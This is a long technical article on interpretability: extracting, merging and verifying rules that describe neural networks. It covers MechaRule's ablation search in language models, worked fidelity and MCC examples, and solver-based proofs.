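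The team tested it on small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, that predict breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Rewarding brevity reduced the average number of conditions from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 14, usually with little loss of accuracy. The average for breast cancer was 1.5, so some runs ended with a single condition.

The program selects rules for their fidelity to the network, but Kodavanti and colleagues report the rules' accuracy on the true diagnoses. In one breast-cancer test, the network learned from patients with typical values and then classified patients with extreme ones. The network was right 75.9% of the time, and the rules, without the reward for brevity, were right 90.9% of the time. The researchers present this as an advantage, which it is for a doctor who wants a diagnosis. But the rules fail as a description of the network, because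 a 15-point difference in accuracy means they disagree with it on at least 15% of patients.

The method can also work without the original data. The program generates random patients within the range of each feature and has the network classify them. The resulting rules were mostly less accurate on real patients. In one test, accuracy on typical breast-cancer patients fell from 93.8% to 88.3%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules had to copy the network's behaviour in regions where it had little training data and was often wrong. If so, these rules may be worse at diagnosis but match more closely how the network would classify unusual patients.

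### Inner working or only answers?

The five recent methods give different kinds of description, which makes their scores hard to compare:

| Method | Predicates | Main result | Size | What the rules describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic, on DistilBERT | Coordinates above a threshold | 80.58% accuracy (model: 80.59%) | 114 clauses | The last step before the answer |
| OthelloGPT trees | Facts about the board | *R*² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 neurons | Up to 16 paths per neuron | When single neurons are active |
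| Redescription mining | Ranges of activations and of clinical measures | Jaccard index of 0.75 in the example | One pair of rules in the example | Cases that share a pattern of activations |
| J-Miner | Words found by the J-lens | 88.8% average fidelity | One 16-variable scorecard per task | Answers, in terms of internal states |
| NeuroRule (2026), short version | Comparisons of input features | 71–96% accuracy on typical patients | 1.5–14 conditions on average | Answers only |

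*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), about models that make predictions from tables of data, sets a stricter standard. A rule has to reproduce how strongly the model favours each answer, and its accuracy has to be within three percentage points of the model's. Its answers must also match the model's case by case, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

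If both answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and a kappa of 0.8 requires a fidelity of 90%. J-Miner's scorecards reach that fidelity on three of the six tasks in the table. NeuroRule's breast-cancer rules fail the accuracy requirement for patients with extreme values because they are more accurate than the network by too wide a margin.

A rule can satisfy all of these requirements and still describe only the answers, so the last requirement is an intervention that preserves only the components named in the rule. If the model relied on something else, its answers should change and no longer match the rule. The OthelloGPT replacements come closest to such a test, although the rest of the network was still running and only some of the neurons had good trees. J-Miner's deletions change the text, not the components, and NeuroRule names no components to preserve. MechaRule, the system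 of Sovrano and colleagues, uses ablation to choose the components before it writes its final rules.

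## Can a rule be tied to the neurons that cause a behaviour?

A rule fitted to a model's answers can match nearly all of them without including anything the model uses to produce them. MechaRule, which Sovrano and colleagues presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, tries to avoid this. It finds parts of a language model where ablating the part changes the model's answers, then writes a rule for each part that predicts which answers will change.

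The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not hidden units. In Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model tested, each coordinate combines the activations of 8,960 hidden units, so a rule about one coordinate may describe the joint effect of many hidden units.

### Arithmetic by many small heuristics

Arithmetic suits this approach because earlier research had found neurons involved in it that seem to follow simple rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure, such as adding column by column, or memorised answers. Many neurons each follow a rough rule of thumb, and their combined effect favours the right answer.

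For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B activates strongly because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get a higher score from both. A few more such neurons could make 158 the highest-scoring number, although no individual neuron computes it.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the middle and late layers to do arithmetic when the other neurons there were replaced with their average activations. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic, counting a match when the problems that activated the neuron overlapped by at least 60% with those that fitted the heuristic. Setting all the neurons matched to one heuristic to zero cut accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy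 on other problems usually fell less.

Some researchers think models use a real algorithm instead. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) summarises evidence for a "Clock" method, in which a model represents numbers as positions on a spiral and adds them by rotation. Both accounts could be partly right, since a model might use some neurons for rough estimates and others for exact digits.

Heuristics also explain some errors outside arithmetic. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. When the two quantities were close, the actual difference between them explained only 2% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%.

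Most of the evidence for arithmetic heuristics comes from models that read a number like 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently. The Qwen2 models in the MechaRule study read numbers digit by digit.

### The four stages of MechaRule

The arithmetic experiment uses about 359,000 problems. They cover every addition, subtraction and multiplication of two whole numbers from 0 to 299, and every division of two from 1 to 299. Sovrano and colleagues proceed as follows:

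1. **Learn rules that separate success from failure.** A language model compares problems that the tested model got right and wrong, and proposes predicates such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A program called RuleSHAP then builds if-then rules that predict which answers are correct. This stage looks only at questions and answers, like the pedagogical methods.
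2. **Narrow the candidates.** For each of the five best rules, the program picks a varied sample of problems that fit the rule and problems that don't. It estimates from gradients how much each coordinate contributes to the difference between the two groups, and keeps the highest-ranked coordinates.
3. **Ablate groups and split those that matter.** The program replaces a whole group of coordinates with their average values while the model writes its answer. If enough answers change, it splits the group in two and tests each half, until it reaches single coordinates.
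4. **Learn a rule for each localised coordinate.** The program ablates the coordinate on its own, records which answers change, and runs RuleSHAP again to predict those changes from the predicates.

The third stage searches for coordinates whose ablation makes a correct answer from the model wrong and, separately, for coordinates whose ablation corrects a wrong answer.

The second stage does not always narrow the search. In Qwen2-1.5B it kept all 43,008 of the model's MLP output coordinates (28 layers of 1,536), so all of the saving came from group ablation.

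To score the rules, Sovrano and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here the variables are whether the rule predicts a change and whether the answer really changes:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* counts the changes the rule predicts correctly, *TN* the unchanged answers it predicts correctly, *FP* the changes it predicts that don't happen, and *FN* the changes it misses. An MCC of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 means the rule is no better than chance, and −1 means every prediction is wrong.

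Suppose ablating an invented coordinate changes 120 of 1,000 answers, and its rule is "the sum ends in 0". The rule covers 80 of the changed answers and 20 unchanged ones, which leaves 40 missed changes and 860 correct predictions of no change. Then

MCC = (80 × 860 − 20 × 40) / √(100 × 120 × 880 × 900) ≈ 0.698

Sovrano and colleagues consider a rule high-quality if it scores at least 0.70, so this one would narrowly fail. A rule that never predicted a change would score 0.

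### A small group-ablation search

Suppose a layer has 16 coordinates and only number 6 matters. The program splits a group if ablating it changes at least 20% of the answers. With invented results, the search would go like this:

| Round | Groups ablated | Answers changed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 60% | Split |
| 2 | 1–8 and 9–16 | 59% and 3% | Split 1–8, discard 9–16 |
| 3 | 1–4 and 5–8 | 4% and 58% | Discard 1–4, split 5–8 |
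| 4 | 5–6 and 7–8 | 57% and 2% | Split 5–6, discard 7–8 |
| 5 | 5 and 6 | 1% and 56% | Keep 6 |

This takes nine ablations instead of 16. Doubling the number of coordinates adds only one round, so the saving grows quickly. With 1,024 coordinates and one that matters, the search takes 21 ablations. If ten matter, it takes at most 151, wherever they are.

Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace the idea to Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the US army could screen recruits for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. One negative result would clear everyone in the pool. Pooling helps only when positives are rare. Once they make up more than about 37% of the total, no scheme that must find them all with certainty can guarantee fewer tests than testing each sample separately.

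Ablating coordinates together is less reliable than blood tests because the effects can cancel out. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 2 points, with coordinate A adding 3 points to that lead and coordinate B subtracting 3. Ablating A alone puts the rival ahead by 1 point and changes the answer. Ablating both leaves the lead at 2 points, so the program would discard the pair and never find A.

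MechaRule relies on this being uncommon. Sovrano and colleagues use the term "overtopping" for cases where a few strong coordinates dominate their group, so their effect is still visible when the program ablates the whole group. In one test on layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, all the sampled answers were correct before ablation, and ablating a group of 475 coordinates left at most 1% of them correct. Ablating one half of the group had the same effect, while ablating the other half left more than 80% correct. The search eventually reached a single coordinate, and ablating it alone left at most 3% correct.

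Each test uses at most 64 problems that fit the rule and 64 that don't, so the measured rates are uncertain. To avoid discarding strong coordinates by bad luck, the program compares the highest statistically plausible rate, rather than the measured rate, with the 20% threshold. For example, if 7 of 64 answers (11%) change, the highest plausible rate is 21%, so the program keeps the coordinate. The list of localised coordinates therefore includes some whose measured effect is well below 20%.

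### What MechaRule found

The arithmetic results for the three models are:

| | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 71.8% | 55.2% | 2.0% |
| Localised coordinates | 135 | 40 | 310 |
| With a rule scoring at least 0.70 on held-out problems | 114 | 12 | 115 |
| Correct answers that at least one ablation breaks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong answers that at least one ablation corrects | 72.8% | 48.6% | 11.7% |

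In the paper's safety experiment, MechaRule also found coordinates that affect whether the same models comply with harmful requests. Across both experiments it localised 1,749 coordinates, 399 of which (23%) had rules that scored at least 0.70 on held-out data. Most of the coordinates therefore affect the models' behaviour in ways that the available predicates don't describe well.

The number of good rules depends partly on how they are scored. In Qwen2-7B, 114 coordinates passed when the program wrote each rule from training problems and scored it on held-out ones, but only 41 passed when it used all the problems for both steps. This is surprising because fitting and scoring on the same data normally gives higher scores. A coordinate's held-out score could be high by luck if ablating it changes only a few held-out answers.

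GPT-J's low accuracy also matters when interpreting its 115 good rules. The model gets only 2% of the 359,000 problems right, so its 100% coverage of correct answers applies to about 7,000 problems.

To test whether the rules from the first stage help, the team repeated the whole process with other ways of dividing the problems. In one version, the program sorted them by the model's internal states without any rule. In another, it learned deliberately false rules from shuffled records of success and failure. A third kept the real rules but chose the sample at random instead of for variety. The table gives the number of coordinates with rules on held-out data, across both experiments.

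| Division of the problems | Any rule | MCC at least 0.70 | MCC at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules, varied sample | 1,486 | 399 | 12 |
| No rules | 1,211 | 342 | 10 |
| Learned rules, random sample | 1,170 | 258 | 6 |
| False rules | 242 | 124 | 5 |

Starting from learned rules produced the most high-quality results, but only 17% more than starting with no rules. Choosing a varied sample made a larger difference. False starting rules did badly mainly because the program found far fewer coordinates with them. Of the final rules it did find this way, 51% reached 0.70, compared with 27% when it started from learned rules. A sensible starting rule seems to help the search find coordinates, but there is no sign that it makes the final rules more accurate.

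### Breaking answers and correcting them

MechaRule found 129 of the 133 strongest coordinates (97.0%) with 2.14% of the work needed to test every coordinate separately. The strongest coordinates were those that changed at least half of the answers in one of the two groups when ablated. To measure how many the search found, the team ablated all the candidates one by one for a single starting rule in each setting. The search found 66% of all the coordinates above the threshold, and only 57% of those that changed between 20% and 30% of answers.

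Recall also depends heavily on the direction of the change. In arithmetic, MechaRule found these shares of the coordinates identified by separate ablations:

| Model | Ablation breaks correct answers | Ablation corrects wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 120 of 160 | 11 of 168 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 38 of 38 | 3 of 23 |
| GPT-J-6B | 298 of 398 | 10 of 16 |

Coordinates whose ablation corrects wrong answers are not rare in Qwen2-7B, but the search misses them. The four strongest coordinates it missed were all of this kind. This is probably because ablating hundreds of coordinates at once damages the model too much for it to reach the right answer, so the group appears to have no effect even though ablating one member alone would correct some answers. Making a right answer wrong is easier, since any other number will do.

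Coverage counts an answer if ablating any one coordinate on its own changes it. The paper's abstract describes the effect of "ablating the localized agonists", its term for these coordinates, which wrongly suggests that the team ablated them all together. Five coordinates that each changed a different fifth of the answers would have a coverage of 100%. In Qwen2-7B, the single coordinate in layer 4 changed at least 97% of the sampled answers, so the other 134 may add very little.

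The 72.8% figure is the share of wrong answers that at least one of 135 separate ablations corrects, so it doesn't measure how much ablation raises the model's accuracy either. To raise accuracy this way, someone would have to know which coordinate to ablate for each problem, and avoid ablating it on problems the model already gets right. Some corrections may also be due to luck, because 135 attempts produce many different answers. Ablating 135 randomly chosen coordinates would show how many corrections to expect from luck.

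### Does the rule describe what the coordinate does?

The rule attached to a coordinate is a separate claim about which answers the ablation will change, and it could be accurate without showing what the coordinate does. If a model barely gets its multiplications right, almost any damage will break them, so many coordinates would get the rule "the problem is a multiplication" whether or not they are involved in multiplying. A good check would be to add random noise of similar strength and see whether the same rules predict the damage.

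Some coordinates also affect nearly every task. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that disabling a few coordinates with unusually large weights greatly reduces a model's performance on other tasks. The coordinate in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B could be one of these. Only 9 of the 135 arithmetic coordinates also appeared in the safety experiment, so most seem more specific, but testing the strongest ones on ordinary text would give better evidence.

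The effect of replacing a neuron's activation also depends on the replacement value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 hidden neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations barely varied between questions. The neurons were therefore necessary for the model's normal performance but did not store any particular capital.

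MechaRule avoids this mistake by using averages instead of zeros as replacement values, but its results still depend on which values are used. When Sovrano and colleagues used real recorded values close to each coordinate's average, the number of coordinates with rules in Qwen2-7B fell from 135 to 50.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other components may seem to compensate for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged statements true or false. They varied the strength *λ* of the signal from one or two important neurons, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of most other components they examined followed a straight line:

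contribution = constant + *γ* × *λ*

When *γ* is negative, the component always opposes the signal, and its opposition weakens as the signal does. Ablation therefore reduces the opposition, which may look like a backup switching on even though the component is responding to the signal as it always does. If such components strongly oppose a coordinate's signal, the coordinate could fall below MechaRule's threshold despite carrying important information. The averages also remove a different amount of signal from each prompt, so two coordinates with the same score may not have been tested equally strongly.

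### Other neurons, other wordings

Sovrano and colleagues say their ablations are evidence that a coordinate is necessary, but not that it is sufficient or the only one that could have the same effect. Yavuz tested the last point by trying all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 hidden neurons on two-step questions, such as naming the villain in the film whose main character is Simba. Giving the 12 neurons their activations from the first step usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. A rule attached to one set of neurons may therefore describe only one of several ways to change an answer.

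Testing for sufficiency requires the opposite experiment, in which researchers keep the chosen components and ablate the rest. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran both experiments on the hidden neurons that three Llama models use for arithmetic. They looked for neurons that mattered whether a problem was written as a plain sum, a word problem or computer code. In Llama 3 8B, keeping 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per late layer preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, while ablating them sharply reduced it. The experiment left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the neurons are sufficient only with those parts in place.

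The team then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none.

However, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same heuristics in all three formats, although the heuristics overlapped substantially. A neuron can therefore keep contributing to the right answer while the rule that best describes it changes. MechaRule learned its arithmetic rules only from plain sums, in models with at most 7 billion parameters, so its rules would need new tests on word problems and larger models.

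## How are rules merged into one set, and how is the set tested?

MechaRule prunes the clauses of its rules but still produces a separate rule for each coordinate. Other extraction methods often produce long lists of overlapping rules. Merging combines the rules into one set that gives a single answer for every input. Some merging steps only shorten the list, but others change its predictions, so researchers have to test the merged set as well as the individual rules.

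### Merging four rules

Suppose a network sorts emails into "spam" and "normal", and a program has extracted four rules from it:

1. If neuron 3 is active, the answer is "spam".
2. If neurons 3 and 8 are both active, the answer is "spam".
3. If neuron 5 is active, the answer is "spam".
4. If neuron 9 is active, the answer is "normal".

Neurons 3 and 5 both have the label "prizes", and neuron 9 has the label "known sender". On 1,000 invented emails, the network gives these answers:

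| Active neurons | Emails | "Spam" | "Normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, but not 5 or 9 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 5, but not 3 or 9 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 and 5, but not 9 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 9, along with 3 or 5 or both | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 9, but not 3 or 5 | 450 | 5 | 445 |
| None of these three | 300 | 20 | 280 |

A program could merge the rules as follows:

1. **Drop implied rules.** Rule 2 applies only where rule 1 already gives the same answer, so it can go.
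2. **Join neurons that share a label.** The new predicate "prizes" is true if neuron 3 or neuron 5 is active. Rules 1 and 3 now both read "if prizes, then spam".
3. **Drop duplicates.** One of these two identical rules is enough.
4. **Settle conflicts.** On 50 emails, the "prizes" rule and the "known sender" rule disagree. The network usually answers "normal" there, so the "known sender" rule goes first.
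5. **Add a default.** No rule applies to 300 emails. The network answers "normal" to most of them, so that becomes the default.

The table counts an email with no answer, or with two conflicting answers, as a disagreement with the network.

| After this step | Rules | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 4 | 70% | 63% |
| Drop implied rules | 3 | 70% | 63% |
| Join neurons | 3 | 70% | 63% |
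| Drop duplicates | 2 | 70% | 63% |
| Settle conflicts | 2 | 70% | 67% |
| Add a default | 2 and a default | 100% | 95% |

Most of the gain comes from the default. A set with no rules except "always normal" would already have a fidelity of 78%.

Ordering the rules also changes how to read them. The survey *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) distinguishes rule sets from rule lists, in which only the first rule that fits an input applies. In the list above, "if prizes, then spam" therefore means "if prizes and not a known sender, then spam", much like NeSyFOLD's rules with exceptions. To understand the fortieth rule of a long list, a reader has to keep the first 39 in mind.

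### Neurons with the same label

A shared input-side label isn't a good enough reason to join two neurons. Joining neurons 3 and 5 did no harm because the program had already found that both point to "spam". Suppose instead that it had found no rule for neuron 5, and that the network answered "spam" to only 10 of the 60 emails in the second row. Without the join, the default would match the network on the other 50. With it, the "prizes" rule would answer "spam" to all 60 and match the network on only 10, which would lower fidelity by four percentage points.

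Even neurons that point to the same answer can't always be merged into one predicate. A program can give each rule a weight and add up the weights of the rules that apply, instead of ordering the rules. Suppose neurons 3 and 5 each add 2 points for "spam", and neuron 9 adds 3 points for "normal". An email that activates all three gets 4 points for "spam" and 3 for "normal". If the program treats neurons 3 and 5 as one predicate worth 2 points, the answer changes to "normal". If the predicate is worth 4 points, emails that activate only one of the two neurons get too many points for "spam".

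A merged rule can use a single weight if the two neurons it combines are always active together. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) deals with this case in a network that predicts the next event in a sequence, where some neurons have equivalent conditions. Their contributions to the output add up, so the merged rule's weight should be the sum of theirs. If one neuron adds 2 points to an answer and the other subtracts 1.5, the merged rule should add 0.5.

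### Checking for redundancy and conflict

With hundreds of rules, nobody can spot every overlap by eye. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, hand the job to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. It can answer three questions:

- Do two rules conflict? They do if they give different answers and some possible input fits both.
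- Is a rule redundant? It is if every possible input that fits it also fits another rule with the same answer.
- Does the set need a default? It does if some possible input fits no rule.

The solver also needs a description of which inputs are possible. In the paper's example, only people aged 18 or over have a salary, so a rule that requires a salary doesn't need the condition "older than 10".

The result can depend on the order in which the program removes rules. Suppose three rules give the same answer, and one covers emails A and B, another covers B and C, and the third covers A and C. Each rule is redundant while the other two remain, so the program can remove any one of them, but only one. A neuron's absence from a merged set is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

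Siala and colleagues applied these tests to rules that two common tools, Orange and Boomer, had learned directly from data. Redundant rules were fairly rare, but conflicts were common. Among pairs of rules with different answers, about 50% overlapped in Orange and 99% in Boomer. Boomer relies on overlap because it adds up the votes of many rules to reach an accurate answer. As a result, no single rule explains an answer, since the others may outvote it.

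Programs can shorten the set further by also removing any rule that makes no difference on the available data, but this gives a weaker guarantee. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) describes merging five rule-based models that had 175 rules in total. Pruning the rules by their effect on the loss left 62. Testing every subset of those would have taken more than four billion billion tests, so the researchers pruned again by F1 score, which left 16 rules, 13 of them distinct. The merged model also kept 20 rules with no conditions. An "and" of no conditions is always true, so these rules acted as a hidden constant, and the researchers had to add their weights to the model's defaults.

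*Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar result for rules that GPT-4o wrote. Removing the redundant ones left accuracy at 100% on the examples used for distillation. In both cases, a rule that matters only for a rare input could be removed if the data contain no such input.

### Selecting rules by description length

Pruning needs some way to decide whether a rule is worth keeping. The minimum description length principle measures rules and data in the same unit, bits, and prefers the rule set with the smallest total:

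total length = bits to state the rules + bits to state the data, given the rules

*What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) uses this principle in ExplaiNN, a program that looks for groups of neurons that are active together in image classifiers. Its input is a table with a row for each image and a column for each neuron in two neighbouring layers. Each cell records whether the neuron is active for that image. A rule *X* → *Y* states that when the neurons in *X* are active, those in *Y* usually are too. At the output layer, *X* consists of classes, as in "husky → neuron 4". These rules go from the class to the neurons, so they don't predict the network's answer.

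Suppose neuron 4 is active on 100 of 1,000 images. Without any rules, the description has to specify which 100. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 images out of 1,000, which is about 464. Now suppose that 100 of the images show huskies and that neuron 4 is active on 90 of them. With the rule "husky → neuron 4", the description needs:

- about 44 bits to specify which 90 of the 100 huskies activate the neuron
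- about 78 bits to specify the 10 other images that activate it
- roughly 30 bits to state the rule itself

The total is about 152 bits, so the rule saves more than 300 bits. If the neuron were active on only 10 of the huskies, the same share as elsewhere, the first two items would come to about 476 bits. The rule would then make the description longer even before counting the bits needed to encode the rule itself, so ExplaiNN would leave it out.

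Rules are merged only if that saves bits too. If neuron 7 is active on the same 90 huskies, the rule "husky → neurons 4 and 7" specifies those huskies once instead of twice. Real activations are noisier, so ExplaiNN also allows rules that apply when only some of the neurons in *X* are active, and it uses extra bits to correct the exceptions. There are too many possible rule sets to compare them all, so the program starts without rules and repeatedly makes the addition or merger that saves the most bits. It may therefore miss the shortest description.

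Fischer and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on artificial tables of 10,000 rows in which they had hidden between 10 and 500 rules. It recovered the rules with high precision and recall, even when the tables contained almost as much noise as signal. On real networks, it found between a few hundred and 3,000 rules in up to six hours, whereas older rule miners typically return millions. One rule linked seven dog breeds to five neurons in VGG-S, a classifier trained on ImageNet. An image generated to activate all five neurons showed a face typical of these breeds, while images generated for each neuron alone showed little recognisable.

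The team then tested whether the neurons in the rules matter to the network's predictions. For each class, they cut the connections from its rule neurons in the last hidden layer to the class's output. Accuracy on the class fell much further than after cutting the same number of randomly chosen connections, and in most cases it fell to zero. The network often predicted a related class instead, such as "dumbbell" for a barbell.

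This is causal evidence that the neurons contribute to their classes, but random connections are an easy baseline to beat because most of them come from neurons that have little to do with the class. A harder comparison would be to cut the connections that contribute most to the class's score.

### How errors add up

A merged set can be much less reliable than its individual rules. Suppose 50 rules for "spam" are joined by "or", and each wrongly fires on 2% of normal emails, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them wrongly fires on a given email is

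1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The set would therefore call about 64% of normal emails spam. To keep this figure at 5%, each rule would have to wrongly fire on only about 0.1% of normal emails. Both calculations assume that the rules make their mistakes independently. Without that assumption, the combined rate could be anywhere from 2%, if all 50 rules erred on the same emails, to 100%, if no two ever erred on the same email. The merged set needs its own test because the scores of the individual rules don't show how much their mistakes overlap.

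Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran into this problem with labels. Their transcoder has 32,768 units, 32 of which are active on each token. A predictor that recognised 99% of the inactive units would still mark more than 300 of them as active, about ten times the number that are. With their labels, the predictor recognised only about 80%, which implies roughly 6,500 false activations per token.

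Errors also accumulate when rules are chained, as ExplaiNN's can be, from a class back through several layers. Even if each rule holds 90% of the time, the whole chain may never hold. Suppose "*X* → *Y*" holds for 90 of the 100 images that activate *X*, and "*Y* → *Z*" holds for 900 of the 1,000 images that activate *Y*. The 90 images that activate both *X* and *Y* could all be among the 100 exceptions to the second rule, and *Z* would then be inactive on all of them.

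### Fidelity and accuracy of the merged set

The merged email rules agree with the network on 950 of the 1,000 emails. Suppose the network itself is right about 900. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right whenever the rules and the network disagree. If *d* of the 50 disagreements fall on emails that the network got right, then

emails the rules get right = 900 − *d* + (50 − *d*) = 950 − 2*d*

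| Disagreements on emails the network got right (*d*) | Emails the rules get right | Network mistakes the rules repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 of 100 |
| 25 | 900 | 75 of 100 |
| 50 | 850 | 100 of 100 |

Fidelity is 95% in every row, but only the least accurate set repeats all the network's mistakes, so it is the most useful for predicting when the network will fail. A team that selects rules for accuracy would instead choose the set in the top row.

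### Rebuilding a model from its rules

A more demanding test is to build a working model from the rules and measure how well it performs. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie did this in *From MLPs to Logic* (2026) for two small networks that make medical predictions from tables of data. They fitted a decision tree to each network's answers and turned the tree into rules about the input features rather than neurons. Then they built a new network from the rules. Each condition outputs 1 or 0, "and" multiplies these numbers, and "or" combines two rules *A* and *B* as *A* + *B* − *AB*.

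The team also looked for rules to remove. They deleted rules one, two or three at a time, rebuilt the model each time and measured its accuracy. They also ranked the rules by Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when a rule joins each possible combination of the others.

| Model | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| All extracted rules | 0.89 (14 rules) | 0.72 (31 rules) |
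| Best result after deleting rules | 0.92 (11 rules) | 0.73 (28 rules) |
| Rules with high Shapley values | 0.92 (4 rules) | 0.73 (8 rules) |

The breast-cancer rules varied widely in importance. Deleting one rule cut accuracy to 0.36, but deleting any one of eight others made almost no difference. Deleting any one of three "harmful" rules raised accuracy slightly.

Some of the rules may be harmful because their order was lost. All paths through a decision tree start from the same question, so complete paths never conflict. But two of the 14 rules have only one condition each, on different features, so they can't both be complete paths. If the extraction tool produced an ordered list and the new network ignored the order, the short rules would apply to patients whom earlier rules should have handled.

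The improvement from 0.89 to 0.92 is also small. The reported accuracies differ by multiples of about 0.006, which fits a test group of 171 patients, or 30% of the 569 in the data. The gain would then amount to five or six more patients classified correctly. The 0.92 comes from the best of 469 reduced versions, apparently chosen using the same patients, so some of the gain may be luck.

Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't report a figure for it. Their accuracy figures alone would allow the four-rule model and the original network to disagree on anywhere between 2% and 14% of patients. The four-rule model always follows its rules, which is valuable in a clinic, but this doesn't guarantee that the original network follows them.

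Paulo and Belrose tried to rebuild part of a language model, Pythia 160M, from written labels. They first replaced the MLP in its sixth layer with the transcoder. Llama 3 8B then predicted how active each unit should be, based on the unit's label and the text. Its raw predictions marked far too many units as active, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to match how often each unit is actually active.

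Even then, the model predicted text about as badly as when the layer's output was set to zero. Its loss matched that of a version of Pythia trained on 10–15% of the data. The transcoder caused part of the increase in loss, because even with the transcoder's real activations, the model was no better than a version trained on 25% of the data.

Tigges and colleagues reported 73% recovery for high activations, but they replaced the activations of one neuron at a time and used newer models to write the descriptions. Paulo and Belrose replaced thousands of units at once, so the false activations added up.

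### Proving rules with a solver

All these tests cover only the inputs someone has tried. To prove a rule, a solver has to show that a region of inputs contains no counterexample, meaning an input that meets the rule's conditions but for which the network's answer differs from the rule's.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that is small enough to prove by hand. The network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and four neurons that output zero whenever their input reading is negative:

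*A* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*B* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*C* = max(0, 0.5*A* − 0.2*B*)

*D* = max(0, −0.5*A* + 0.1*B*)

Class 1 gets the score *C* − *D* and class 2 gets *D* − *C*. The rule is that if *A* is active and *B* isn't, the answer is class 1. When *B* is 0 and *A* is positive, *C* must be 0.5*A* and *D* must be 0. Class 1 then scores 0.5*A* and class 2 scores −0.5*A*. Class 1 therefore has the higher score for every positive *A*, which proves the rule for infinitely many inputs.

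Larger networks are harder to check because each neuron can be active or inactive, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers such as *Reluplex* (2017) can rule out many combinations together, but no solver is likely to be fast in every case. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proved that deciding whether a rule holds for such a network is co-NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would settle the P versus NP problem.

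Wurm also proved that a finite set of ordinary if-then rules can't determine a network's exact numerical output for every input, unless that output is always the same. Wherever the output varies, a slightly altered network could still satisfy all the rules. This limit doesn't apply to rules about which class a network predicts, so the complete rule list in *NN2Rules* is still possible.

The 2019 study by Gopinath's team applied the solver Reluplex to a network from ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A decision tree found a pattern of active and inactive neurons in layer 5 that fitted 109,417 recorded inputs, all with the answer "clear of conflict". Reluplex could prove the rule only after the program had specified the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The proof then took five minutes, but a rule with 48 conditions is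 hard to read.

Such a rule can still shorten other proofs. Reluplex needed 31 minutes to prove directly that a certain range of flight situations always leads to "clear of conflict", but only seven minutes to prove that these situations always produce the pattern and that the pattern always leads to that answer. These two rules can be chained safely because neither has exceptions.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned the method into an automated tool that uses a newer solver, Marabou. They tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Prophecy first records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and neuron across the training images that fit a rule. It then uses Marabou to search for a counterexample only within those ranges. The check does not cover an image with even one pixel outside its range, even if the image fits the rule.

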